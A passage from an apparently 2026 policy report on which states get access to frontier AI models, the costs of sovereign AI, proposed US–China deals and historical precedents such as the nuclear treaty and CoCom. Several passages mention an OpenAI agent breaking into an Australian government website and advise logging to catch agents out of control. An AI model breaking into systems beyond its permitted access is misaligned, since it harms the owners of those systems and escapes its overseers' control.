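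In November, Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including compulsory reporting by AI companies and a regulator able to fine them. *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (Jose) reports that the bill is due in 2027. A country where OpenAI has no customers or planned data centres would find it harder to enforce such a law. OpenAI does not inform only powerful governments, since it has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. But a small country with weak monitoring would have to trust that the company had found every case and notified the right people.

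### Reasons to think exclusion does less harm

Giving more defenders access to a model also gives attackers more ways to reach it. If each partner had a 0.5 per cent chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 22 per cent with 50 partners and 63 per cent with 200. A leaked account is less serious than the theft of a model's weights because Anthropic can close the account, but an attacker might find many flaws before anyone noticed.

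Most successful break-ins also still depend on basic failings such as missing updates, default passwords and services left open to the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI lets attackers exploit these weaknesses on a larger scale but does not yet let them break into well-maintained systems. The Medicare case fits this view, since the portal was old and Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated". A poor country that has not installed last year's updates should do so before seeking access to Mythos.

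Small organisations used to get some protection because skilled attackers spent their time elsewhere, but this protection has weakened as attacks have become cheaper. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public AI models completed more than half of a simulated attack on a company. A full attempt cost about £65, so a thousand attempts would cost about £65,000. No model completed the whole attack, and the centre found such attacks fairly easy to detect. Cyberattacks can seriously harm a country even without AI. In 2022 a ransomware campaign, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment, led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency.

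Excluded states may benefit if restricting a model prevents misuse. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April without safeguards, attackers and defenders everywhere would have started using it at the same time. Under the restriction, fewer attackers can use such a model for L months, while software companies repair flaws in software that the excluded state also uses. If the companies' updates did half of the state's repair work, its six months of vulnerability would fall to three and would also begin later. Exclusion therefore looks worse for a state than being a partner, but better than a general release without safeguards. The benefit disappears if the model leaks early or if the excluded state's main enemy is on the approved list.

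### Who bears each risk

Producer states and developers make most of the decisions about access, but others bear much of the risk. Low-income states are the worst placed overall because they have little influence over developers and few people to repair their systems. Sudden withdrawal is a partial exception, since a hospital that has never used a frontier model can't lose access to one. Developers also lose sales and face new regulation, which gives them a reason to support prompt reporting and wider access. The ratings below are judgements based on the events of 2026 and assume the restricted model is American.

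| Risk | Producer state | Developers | Users in allied countries | Low-income states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers get a comparable model before defenders do | Low: its agencies and companies get models first | Medium: blame and stricter rules if a model leaks | Medium: some get early access, others wait months | High: few or no early partners, and slow repairs |
| Sudden withdrawal | Low to medium: its government decides, but its own users lost access in June | Medium: lost sales and trust | High: heavy use and little contractual protection | Low now, but rising with use |
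| No view of the tests | Low: it has its own testing centre | Low: they run many of the tests | Medium: Britain tests many models, the EU got Mythos late | High: they depend on what others publish |
| Accidents from abroad | Low to medium: its own companies are targets too, but its courts can reach the developer | Medium: costs of investigation and possible fines | Medium: late notice, but some influence | High: they may never find out |

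## What excluded states can do, and whether it adds new racers

An excluded state can secure its own computer systems without anyone's permission, but almost no state could afford to train a frontier model. Its intermediate options are to bargain for guaranteed access, run open-weight models domestically or share computers with its neighbours. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining the cheaper measures, so that losing access to a foreign model would weaken a country's services without stopping them. The costs in the table are rough estimates, mostly from their paper.

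| Option | Indicative cost | Who could still interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic cyber resilience | Depends on the state of existing systems | Nobody abroad |
| Guaranteed access | Negotiation, and perhaps cheap electricity | The supplier or its government |
| Open-weight models on domestic computers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Chip suppliers, and developers that stop publishing weights |
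| Shared regional computers | $3–5 billion for 100,000 chips | Chip suppliers and the other members |
| Training at the frontier | About $500 billion over four years for a group of allies | Chip suppliers |

### Basic security and guaranteed access

Woodward and Rogoyski think a state with little money would almost certainly get more protection from basic security, such as installing updates and watching networks for intruders, than from training a model. They also recommend that organisations give each AI agent access only to the systems it needs, make sure administrators can withdraw that access, and keep logs detailed enough to reveal an agent that is out of control.

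These measures help no matter which model an attacker uses, and no foreign government can take them away. But they don't reveal undiscovered flaws, and they don't help a company whose foreign competitors work faster with a better model.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to protect against a sudden cut-off by using at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and by practising switching to an open-weight model. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly directs American national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep control of their own systems.

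A contract can require a supplier to give notice, but it can't stop the supplier's government from ordering an immediate shutdown. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want governments to negotiate with each other for published criteria, advance consultation, remedies and exemptions for allies. Even with such an agreement, an excluded state would need some way to make the producer state keep to it.

*Cut Off*, a May 2026 essay by Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment think tank, suggests that countries offer American companies cheap electricity for data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. If a company broke the agreement, the host country could cut off the power and leave it with an expensive, idle data centre. If the US government forced the company to break it, the government would face angry lobbying from the American technology industry. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that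 a big data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build, so a country that could provide a gigawatt in one to two years would have something to bargain with.

The June shutdown suggests that such a deal would not prevent a closure. Anthropic had foreign revenue to lose and still cut off every user within hours of the order. The deal might shorten a closure, because more American companies would lose money each day it lasted. Only countries with a lot of spare electricity could make such a deal.

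Other countries could bargain with something else that producer states need. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) argues that this works best when the need is continuous. Chipmakers always need machines and expertise from the Dutch company ASML, whereas a country that sells its training data once may have nothing left to bargain with. Chatham House similarly advises countries to concentrate on one or two specialities and trade them for long-term access. But Washington may add new demands later. *The AI Divide* cites reports that a technology deal with Britain stalled in December 2025 over food safety standards.

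### Why a willing supplier may still ration access

A foreign customer may have permission to use a model and still not get enough of it. Leicht contrasts frontier AI with ordinary software, which costs Microsoft very little to supply to one more country. Each answer from a frontier model takes computing power that the developer could have sold to another customer. If a developer can serve 100 hospitals and 120 want its model, it can add a foreign hospital only by turning another one away.

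Leicht points out that Anthropic was so short of computing power in the spring that it was looking for space in other companies' data centres, including one belonging to its rival xAI. In April, the White House had already given limited computing power as one reason for opposing more Mythos partners. Leicht thinks Washington might eventually give American companies priority access to American models. Greater efficiency should make a model as good as Mythos cheap within a year, but he doesn't expect it to end the shortage, because he thinks Mythos's successor will cost more to run than Mythos did.

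A shortage doesn't have to divide users by country, because the developer could charge more. A German bank would then get access before a small American charity. Supply is also growing quickly, with the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rising 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Leicht's argument is strongest for the newest models, and for poor countries whose hospitals and ministries can't outbid foreign companies. For richer countries, it depends on a producer state deciding to put its own users first.

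### Running open-weight models at home

A state that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to compete for a foreign developer's capacity, though it still has to buy chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, many more than are needed to hold its weights in memory. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a 100,000-chip cluster has a capital cost of $3–5 billion, or $30,000–50,000 per chip, so a 64-chip installation would cost about $2–3 million. Their estimate for the whole country is much higher because a national service would need many installations, as well as electricity and staff.

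By one estimate, adapting an open-weight model to a national language or a particular field costs less than $10 million. Testing models independently and training people to run them would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Without this spending, a state could own the computers to run a model but be unable to judge whether it was safe to use in a hospital.

Domestic models protect a country against suddenly losing access to foreign models, provided it stores the weights itself and doesn't rely on a foreign hosting company. They are also good enough for much defensive work, such as sorting security alerts, reviewing code and deciding which updates to install first. Woodward and Rogoyski call this kind of capability "a floor, not parity", because attackers may have better models.

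The supply of new open-weight models also depends on politics in the countries that produce them. After reports in July that the US government might restrict Chinese open-weight models, the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, asked it to preserve access to them. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite about Chinese models the same week. A US restriction could stop American hosting companies from running Chinese models for foreign customers.

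### Sharing computers

States that can't afford enough computers on their own can buy them together. The University of Cape Town, for example, has a grant of about $4.2 million for shared computers, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security. It plans to serve about 300 users at five or more institutions by the project's third year. The grant is enough to support research but far too little to train a frontier model.

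The European Union has much larger plans. Its InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and help build four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. Colossus 2, a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has about 550,000.

Even one gigafactory could do a large training run. If each of its 100,000 chips did 400 trillion operations a second, as an H100 might in practice, it would need about a month to do the 10²⁶ operations in China's draft definition of a frontier model. The largest Chinese training runs known in October used about a fifth as many operations, which would take it about six days. If the plans went ahead, a group of rich states could therefore get enough chips to train a model near the frontier.

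Europe would need more than the chips for one training run to become a frontier developer. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing power as the final run, because developers also run experiments and make failed attempts. A gigafactory would have many other users, and its operators would need researchers who already know how to train such models. Industrial electricity also costs about twice as much in Europe as in the United States, and the chips would still come from abroad.

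### What it costs to reach the frontier and stay there

Woodward and Rogoyski's range for the annual growth in training costs, a factor of two to three and a half, combines two estimates. Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models that each ranked in the top ten for computing power used when they came out. They found that the cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Epoch AI's more recent estimate is 3.5-fold a year. Starting from GPT-4, which cost $40 million in March 2023, the slower rate gives a training cost of about $1.1 billion by January 2027 and the faster one about $4.7 billion.

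These figures include only the value that the chips and other hardware lose during training, plus electricity, but a newcomer has to buy the hardware first. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million, twenty times the cost of the run. At the same ratio, a $1 billion run would need $20 billion of hardware, though the newcomer could reuse it or rent it out afterwards.

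A state can save a great deal by staying a year behind the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research showing that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. Epoch AI finds that a dollar buys 49 per cent more chip performance each year. Together, these trends would let a state match a $1 billion model for about $240 million a year later. By then, a new frontier model would cost $3.5 billion at Epoch AI's rate of growth, about fifteen times as much.

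The claim that the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power also comes from Epoch AI. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that, in May 2025, the United States hosted about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China 15 per cent. The data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of worldwide performance. Epoch AI considered the sample broadly representative but warned that countries' shares could change dramatically, and it has since replaced the dataset.

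The figure is also based on where the computers are, so a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia doesn't add to China's share. The phrase "control about 90 per cent" is therefore too strong. Still, the estimate would have to be very wrong for any third country to be close. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that companies owned about 80 per cent of AI computing power by 2025, up from 40 per cent in 2019. A government that wanted a frontier programme would have to buy or rent most of the computing power it needed.

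Leicht thinks a group of allied democracies could still do it. He estimates that it would cost about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year, according to Reed, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year. The allies would spend less than a fifth as much per year, although those companies also use their computers for many things besides training frontier models.

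The allies might find it easier to hire researchers than they would have a few years ago. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. But the allies would have to agree on where to build, who would be in charge and who could use the model first. Winter-Levy and Leicht warn that an underfunded attempt could leave a country in an unprofitable second tier, close to the frontier but never reaching it. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, recommend that middle powers compete to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies, a race they could even lead.

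### What governments announced and what they built

CNAS tracks 184 government-backed projects meant to make countries less dependent on foreign AI. Its *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 41 new ones in the first half of 2026, compared with 51 in the previous six months. The data end in June, too early to show much about how governments responded to the shutdown. They do show that governments were already starting many such projects before the shutdown, partly because they feared that foreign suppliers might cut them off.

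Investment totals are much less reliable than project counts, because they mix early plans with signed contracts and money already spent. CNAS lists a $3.54 billion budget for a government cloud in Abu Dhabi with more than 4,000 AI chips. At Woodward and Rogoyski's prices, 4,000 chips would cost $120–200 million, so the budget presumably covers much more than chips. The ten biggest spenders account for about 90 per cent of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two thirds. Most other countries have disclosed a few hundred million dollars at most.

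The immediate reactions to the June shutdown were mostly warnings, advice and requests for access. The French president said that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. The European Commission kept trying to get access to Mythos. In India, a lawyer told Business Standard that companies should buy models from more than one region and run open-weight models themselves. The founder of an Indian security company said the shutdown had turned a long-term ambition for Indian AI into "near-term resilience policy".

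India already had 11 sovereign AI projects before the June shutdown, more than any other country, and had added four computing programmes in the first half of the year, around the time of its February AI summit. The EU's gigafactory plans also predate the shutdown. Canada and France already had their own developers, Cohere and Mistral. In February, Winter-Levy and Leicht wrote that American and Chinese frontier models were better than anything either company had built, and saw no sign of the gap narrowing.

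Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, is the most obvious test of whether an independent developer can compete. Even a good result would not show that the shutdown had created a new racer, because Mistral had been training models for years and had only four months to respond. A columnist in Business Standard wrote in July that Mistral had lost a great deal of ground in recent months. In early December, the best open-weight model was still Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the frontier. To count as a new frontier developer, Mistral would need to get closer than that and stay there with its next models. Epoch AI's data link Mistral to a large data centre campus planned in France, with close to 500,000 chips, which might help but was not due until 2028.

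### Whether any of this adds a racer

So far, exclusion and the fear of it have mainly increased demand for domestic data centres and open-weight models. Infrastructure made up 80 per cent of new sovereign AI projects in the first half of 2026, up from 62 per cent in the previous six months. Most national models whose origins are public are adapted from foreign open-weight models.

Some states train their own models from scratch. CNAS counted 21 such projects in June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024, but all the models were far behind the frontier. One of the larger models is A.X K1, which a consortium led by SK Telecom built with South Korean government support. It uses 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters at a time, and its developers trained it on about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token,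 the training took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth as many as the largest Chinese runs.

A small national model can be useful without competing at the frontier. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than one of Meta's models. That gives OpenAI no reason to release its next model sooner, so small national models add almost nothing to competitive pressure at the frontier.

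Greater demand for open-weight models may add new racers. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that if an open model followed four months behind, American companies would have only four months to sell each frontier model before the open one undercut it. How much this makes them hurry depends on how the open model's developer keeps up. Suppose a company earns $1 billion a month from a new model until an equally good open one appears. If the open developer works independently and will be ready on a fixed date, delaying the release by a month costs the company $1 billion. If the open developer has to learn from the company's model after its release, the delay also holds back the open model by a month, so the company earns the same money a month later. Chinese developers both work independently and learn from released models.

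Data centres built outside the United States could slow down or speed up American developers. While chips are scarce, sending them to Abu Dhabi leaves fewer for Texas, which slows American developers a little. But foreign orders help pay for new chip factories, and under the deals that Leicht proposes, American companies would use the foreign data centres. A gigawatt data centre in a friendly country could then speed up an American developer far more than any small national model would. A data centre that only runs open-weight models for local hospitals would have little effect on the race.

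A joint programme on the scale of Leicht's $500 billion could add a real competitor and some of the extra spending estimated in the earlier contest calculation. It would also have to withstand American opposition. Leicht doubts that the US government would accept an open model that gave terrorists and hostile states American-level capabilities after four months. If the allies kept their weights private to avoid this, countries outside their group would still be excluded.

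Allied governments would also need a stronger reason to spend the money than the June shutdown gave them. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, while a data centre ordered on the day the shutdown began would have taken about two years to build. An exclusion likely to last for years would give them a much stronger reason to fund a joint programme, especially if Beijing also stopped its developers from publishing weights.

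## Whether states could agree on a division, and whether it would last

In 2026, each decision to close a model to foreigners came from a single government or company, which could reverse it alone. A division negotiated between the United States and China might last longer, because each would lose something by ending it. No such proposal is publicly known, but the two states could make at least three kinds of deal. They could keep their developers out of each other's markets, jointly withhold dangerous abilities from everyone else, or give other countries access in return for accepting rules.

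### Staying out of each other's markets

If the United States and China agreed only to reserve their home markets for their own developers, American developers would lose almost nothing, since OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to serve Chinese companies. Chinese developers would lose their American users, so Beijing would presumably want something in return, such as chips or freedom to operate in other countries without American interference.

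Other countries would be harder to divide between the two sides. Brazil and Indonesia would not be parties to the deal and could refuse to buy from only one side. Chinese developers also can't publish model weights for Brazil alone, because anyone in the United States can download the same files. Either Chinese developers would have to stop publishing weights, or the United States would have to ban Americans from using them. Open weights have won Chinese companies users all over the world, so the companies might lose more by no longer publishing weights than they would gain from a protected home market.

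### Withholding dangerous abilities from everyone else

The two states could instead keep selling most models everywhere and restrict only those that are too good at tasks such as breaking into networks or designing pathogens. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) lists attacks on infrastructure and help with bioweapons among the risks that concern both countries. Each would benefit from the other's restraint, since criminals can use either country's models to attack hospitals in the other.

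Chinese developers would again give up more, because American companies already keep their weights private and reserve their strongest cyber models for vetted users. The choice of limit would also affect which models were restricted. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench in July, while the leading American models averaged 76 per cent with their safeguards off. A limit of 50 per cent would have restricted those American models and let Moonshot publish Kimi K3, whereas at 30 per cent Moonshot would have had to hold it back.

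Excluded states would have no say in where the limit was set, and the two producer states would keep the restricted models for their own armies and spies. But excluded states would face fewer attackers with advanced tools.

### Certifying countries

An excluded country could do nothing to gain access under either of these deals. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system in which a country could gain access by changing its laws.

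One proposal would create a new international organisation to set minimum standards for regulating civilian AI and check whether each country meets them. It would certify whole countries, not companies or models. Participating states would ban imports from uncertified countries if AI was used anywhere in the goods' supply chain, and could stop exporting AI chips to those countries. The organisation could make both trade bans a condition of certification, so that no member could profit by trading with outsiders.

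The proposal draws on how states already police aviation, shipping and money laundering. For example, if the American aviation regulator finds that a country supervises its airlines badly, those airlines can't add flights to the United States.

The reward for joining grows with the number of members. Suppose a country exports $10 billion of goods made with AI each year and would have to spend $3 billion a year to meet the standards. If certified countries buy a fifth of those exports, it loses $2 billion by staying out, which is less than it would spend to join, so it stays out. If they buy half, it would lose $5 billion, so it joins, and joining becomes more attractive for the next country. The system would therefore need some large importers from the start. If Washington and Beijing each ran a rival system, a swing state might have to satisfy two sets of rules or lose part of its trade.

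The money-laundering rules suggest that such pressure can work. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets those rules, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates that being on the list reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP, even though the task force does not tell members to stop doing business there. But many grey-listed countries are poor and lack trained regulators. An AI certificate would probably also be hardest to get for the countries that most need help with cybersecurity.

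Certification would cover the developer's home country as well as the countries that want its models. A standard could have helped Australia in June, when an OpenAI agent broke into a government website, by requiring the United States to make OpenAI report the breach. But the United States would have to let outsiders judge its regulation. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News. The proposal also leaves out military AI, so states could keep competing for strategic advantage.

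### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher in AI law, suggested a smaller club in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The name refers to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Members would regulate frontier AI at home and share its benefits widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also use measures such as export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop outsiders from undermining those commitments.

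A country would therefore join for a share of the benefits and for access to chips. These incentives work only while members control most of the supply of advanced chips. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while they tried to build up their own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If he is right, the threat of losing American chips will work for years. A country that could buy good enough chips from Huawei would have less reason to join.

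By Stafford and Trager's reasoning, a club that shared weights or training would probably last longer than one that offered only hosted access.

### What the nuclear treaty achieved

The main precedent for giving states access to a technology in return for restraint is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. It lets the five states that tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them. The other members promise never to acquire any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

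President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The treaty is only one of the reasons the number stayed low. Weapons programmes are also expensive, and American protection gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less need for one.

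India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the system "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. Many members complain that the five nuclear powers have not disarmed. In 2008, the main exporting countries also made the treaty's rewards less exclusive by agreeing to sell India civilian nuclear technology, although it was still outside the treaty and had tested weapons. The United States could weaken an AI agreement in the same way by rewarding friendly countries that ignored the safety rules. In July, it relaxed chip controls for the United Arab Emirates, reportedly because of their support in the conflict with Iran.

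The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while a bomb usually needs about 90 per cent, so inspectors can tell fuel from weapons material. But the same AI model can repair software or attack it. Anyone with a model's weights can also copy them, which is impossible with uranium. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little, whereas better methods halve the computing power needed for a given AI ability about every eight months. If a treaty set its limit at 10²⁶ operations, developers could get the same ability with about an eighth as many after two years.

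### What CoCom achieved

The United States and its allies founded CoCom in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc, and later China. It had no treaty, and each of its members, 17 by the end, could veto a sale. They disbanded it in 1994, after the Soviet threat that had united them was gone.

Soviet computers fell years behind Western ones, though the planned economy may have been as much to blame as CoCom's export controls. Some restricted goods also got past the controls. Between 1982 and 1984, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. The deal was worth about $17 million, far less than the cost of finding quieter submarines.

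The Soviet government denounced Western export controls as discrimination. Under American pressure, neutral Austria and Sweden tightened their own export rules in the 1980s to keep their access to Western technology. Even America's allies resisted when controls hurt their businesses. In 1982, President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions within five months.

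The goods CoCom controlled were harder to copy than software. The Soviet Union copied the design of IBM's System/360 computers but still had to manufacture every machine, whereas a copied AI model works as well as the original on any suitable computer. But hosted access is easier to control than anything on CoCom's lists, because the supplier never hands over the model.

CoCom was also an alliance against a rival, and a deal to withhold dangerous AI would need the rival's help. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a better precedent. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, the United States and the Soviet Union joined other exporters in tightening the rules on nuclear sales. They could cooperate during the Cold War because neither wanted more nuclear states and neither had to give up any of its own weapons. A deal to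 withhold AI would have the same advantage, but it would restrict models that companies want to sell to millions of customers, whereas few countries ever sold reactors.

### What each side would have to check

| Deal | What to check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Staying out of each other's markets | Where each side's customers are | Resellers hide customers, and anyone can download published weights |
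| Withholding dangerous abilities | What each model can do and who may use it | Testers need access to secret models |
| Access in return for restraint | Whether a country trains large models of its own | Developers can hide chips or rent them abroad |

Excluded countries would also need to check that suppliers kept their promises, since access to an older or slower model could look like full access from outside.

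Limits on training would be the hardest for inspectors to verify. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they hold, and that developers keep a record of how they trained the model. Inspectors could then repeat short stretches of the training and check the results against the snapshots. But they would need to know where the chips were, and current American rules provide no reliable way to track chips after a sale.

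A secret site could be quite small. At the 400 trillion operations per second per chip assumed earlier, 10,000 H100 chips would need about nine and a half months to do 10²⁶ operations. If each chip used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site would draw 14 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized factory. It would be hard to tell from an ordinary data centre in satellite images.

Inspections can also reveal secrets. A nuclear inspector can weigh uranium without learning how to build a better bomb, but an inspector who copied an AI model's weights would have the whole model. Each side would probably want inspections done on sealed computers in the developer's building, and would then have to trust that the computers were testing the right model. Rendall and colleagues suggest that more advanced AI could help monitor arms-control agreements, but both sides would first have to trust the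 AI.

### Dividing markets may be illegal

Companies can't legally carry out a market deal by themselves. Under the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, an agreement between competitors to divide customers or territories is illegal whatever its effects, and managers can go to prison for it. European law also bans market sharing, including by foreign companies if the agreement affects trade in Europe. If OpenAI and Moonshot agreed to leave Germany to OpenAI, the European Commission could fine each of them up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue.

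A company has a better defence if its government ordered it to stay out of a market, but courts can take years to decide whether that defence applies. American buyers of vitamin C sued Chinese manufacturers in 2005 for fixing prices, and China's commerce ministry told the court that it had required the manufacturers to coordinate. A jury still found against them in 2013, and the court ordered them to pay about $147 million. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that American courts do not have to accept a foreign government's account of its own law as conclusive. An appeals court ended the case in the manufacturers' favour in 2021 because Chinese law had required them to act as they did.

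Governments have limited trade by agreement before. In 1981, Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States, which protected American carmakers but raised prices for American buyers. World Trade Organization rules have banned such agreements for goods since 1995. Hosted AI is more like a service, so the ban might not apply to it. Governments could also claim a national security exception, which would be easier to justify for a deal on dangerous abilities than for one that protected OpenAI from cheaper Chinese models.

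### When cheating pays

An agreement can last only if both sides expect to gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. Suppose continued cooperation is worth $50 billion to each state, and being first to a decisive AI is worth $2 trillion. If each month of undetected cheating raises a state's chance of being first by a quarter of a percentage point, that month is worth $5 billion. A state then gains more by cheating than by cooperating if it goes undetected for more than ten months, about as long as the secret training run above would take. If being first were worth $10 trillion, the threshold would fall to two months.

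These figures are hypothetical, but they illustrate why dividing customers is easier than limiting development. Secret sales in the other side's market bring in some revenue but are soon noticed, because customers tell others about them. Secret research could bring the strategic advantage that both sides want, and it could stay hidden inside the laboratory. States are therefore more likely to keep an agreement to divide markets than one to limit development, although dividing markets does less to slow the race.

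A profitable market deal might still help to enforce limits on research if both were part of one agreement, because a state caught cheating on research would also lose its protected market. In the example, adding $50 billion to the value of cooperation would mean that cheating had to go undetected for twenty months, rather than ten, to be worthwhile. But this would stop working as decisive AI came closer, because a government that expected its rival to reach it within a year would not care much about revenue in later years.

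Suspicion could break the agreement even if both governments wanted to keep it. A state that obeys the rules while its rival cheats falls further behind over time, so it may start to cheat because it thinks the other already has. Such suspicions would be hard to correct because AI systems are harder to count than missiles.

### What the G7 discussed in June

The G7 summit in Évian, France, began three days after the June order to Anthropic. Leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to three diplomatic sources cited in *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. Much of the discussion was with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at a dinner on 15 June.

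One source said the partners could be countries or companies. If Washington approved countries, the German government could presumably choose which German hospitals got access. If Washington approved companies one by one, it could leave out most German hospitals and still call Germany a partner.

No G7 agreement on access is known to have followed, and the EU kept negotiating separately for access to Mythos. The return of Fable 5 at the start of July probably made a general agreement less urgent. As reported, the plan didn't require partners to adopt safety rules or give up frontier development. It would have rewarded countries for being close to the United States, which would have given other countries much less reason to change their behaviour than the proposals by O'Keefe and by Trager and colleagues would.

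### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* At their September summit in Washington, they established what the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Its purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

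The United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats, but the fact sheet doesn't define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The channel will depend partly on companies. If an OpenAI agent broke into a Chinese ministry's website, Washington could warn Beijing only after OpenAI had noticed and told Washington. In the Australian case, that first warning took almost three months.

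The other terms listed in Indian Defense News' *US–China Seal $30 Billion Tariff Truce, Launch Super-Intelligence Talks* (2026) concern matters such as tariffs, coal, investment and minerals, and none limits who may use a model or how fast anyone may develop one. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This seems to rule out the kind of organisation that Trager and colleagues want.

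Bessent was more specific in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Common tests would help with a deal on dangerous abilities, because each side would need to understand the other's results. But Bessent also said the two countries would keep competing, and six days later his government announced the new limits on chips and remote access. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

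Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. In the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for more coordination on the security risks of AI and for AI to remain under human control, and Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The account mentions no commitment on access to models or the pace of development, and no separate session of the dialogue, although the White House had said the next exchange would take place by November.

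### Human control of military decisions

The most specific agreement reported from Shenzhen concerns military use of AI. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. By contrast, when President Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House put it in writing.

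Bessent's wording leaves the scope unclear. He first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". A ship's missile defence that fires automatically might break the broader version but not the narrower one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents.

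The agreement to keep humans involved in nuclear decisions would be hard to verify, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is still technically involved. Rendall and colleagues note that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. If controls on chips and models convinced Beijing that it was falling behind militarily, it could become less willing to keep the agreement.

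Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead. Both governments can accept a rule about launching attacks while still racing to build better AI. They would find it much harder to accept a limit on development, because it would affect who wins the race.

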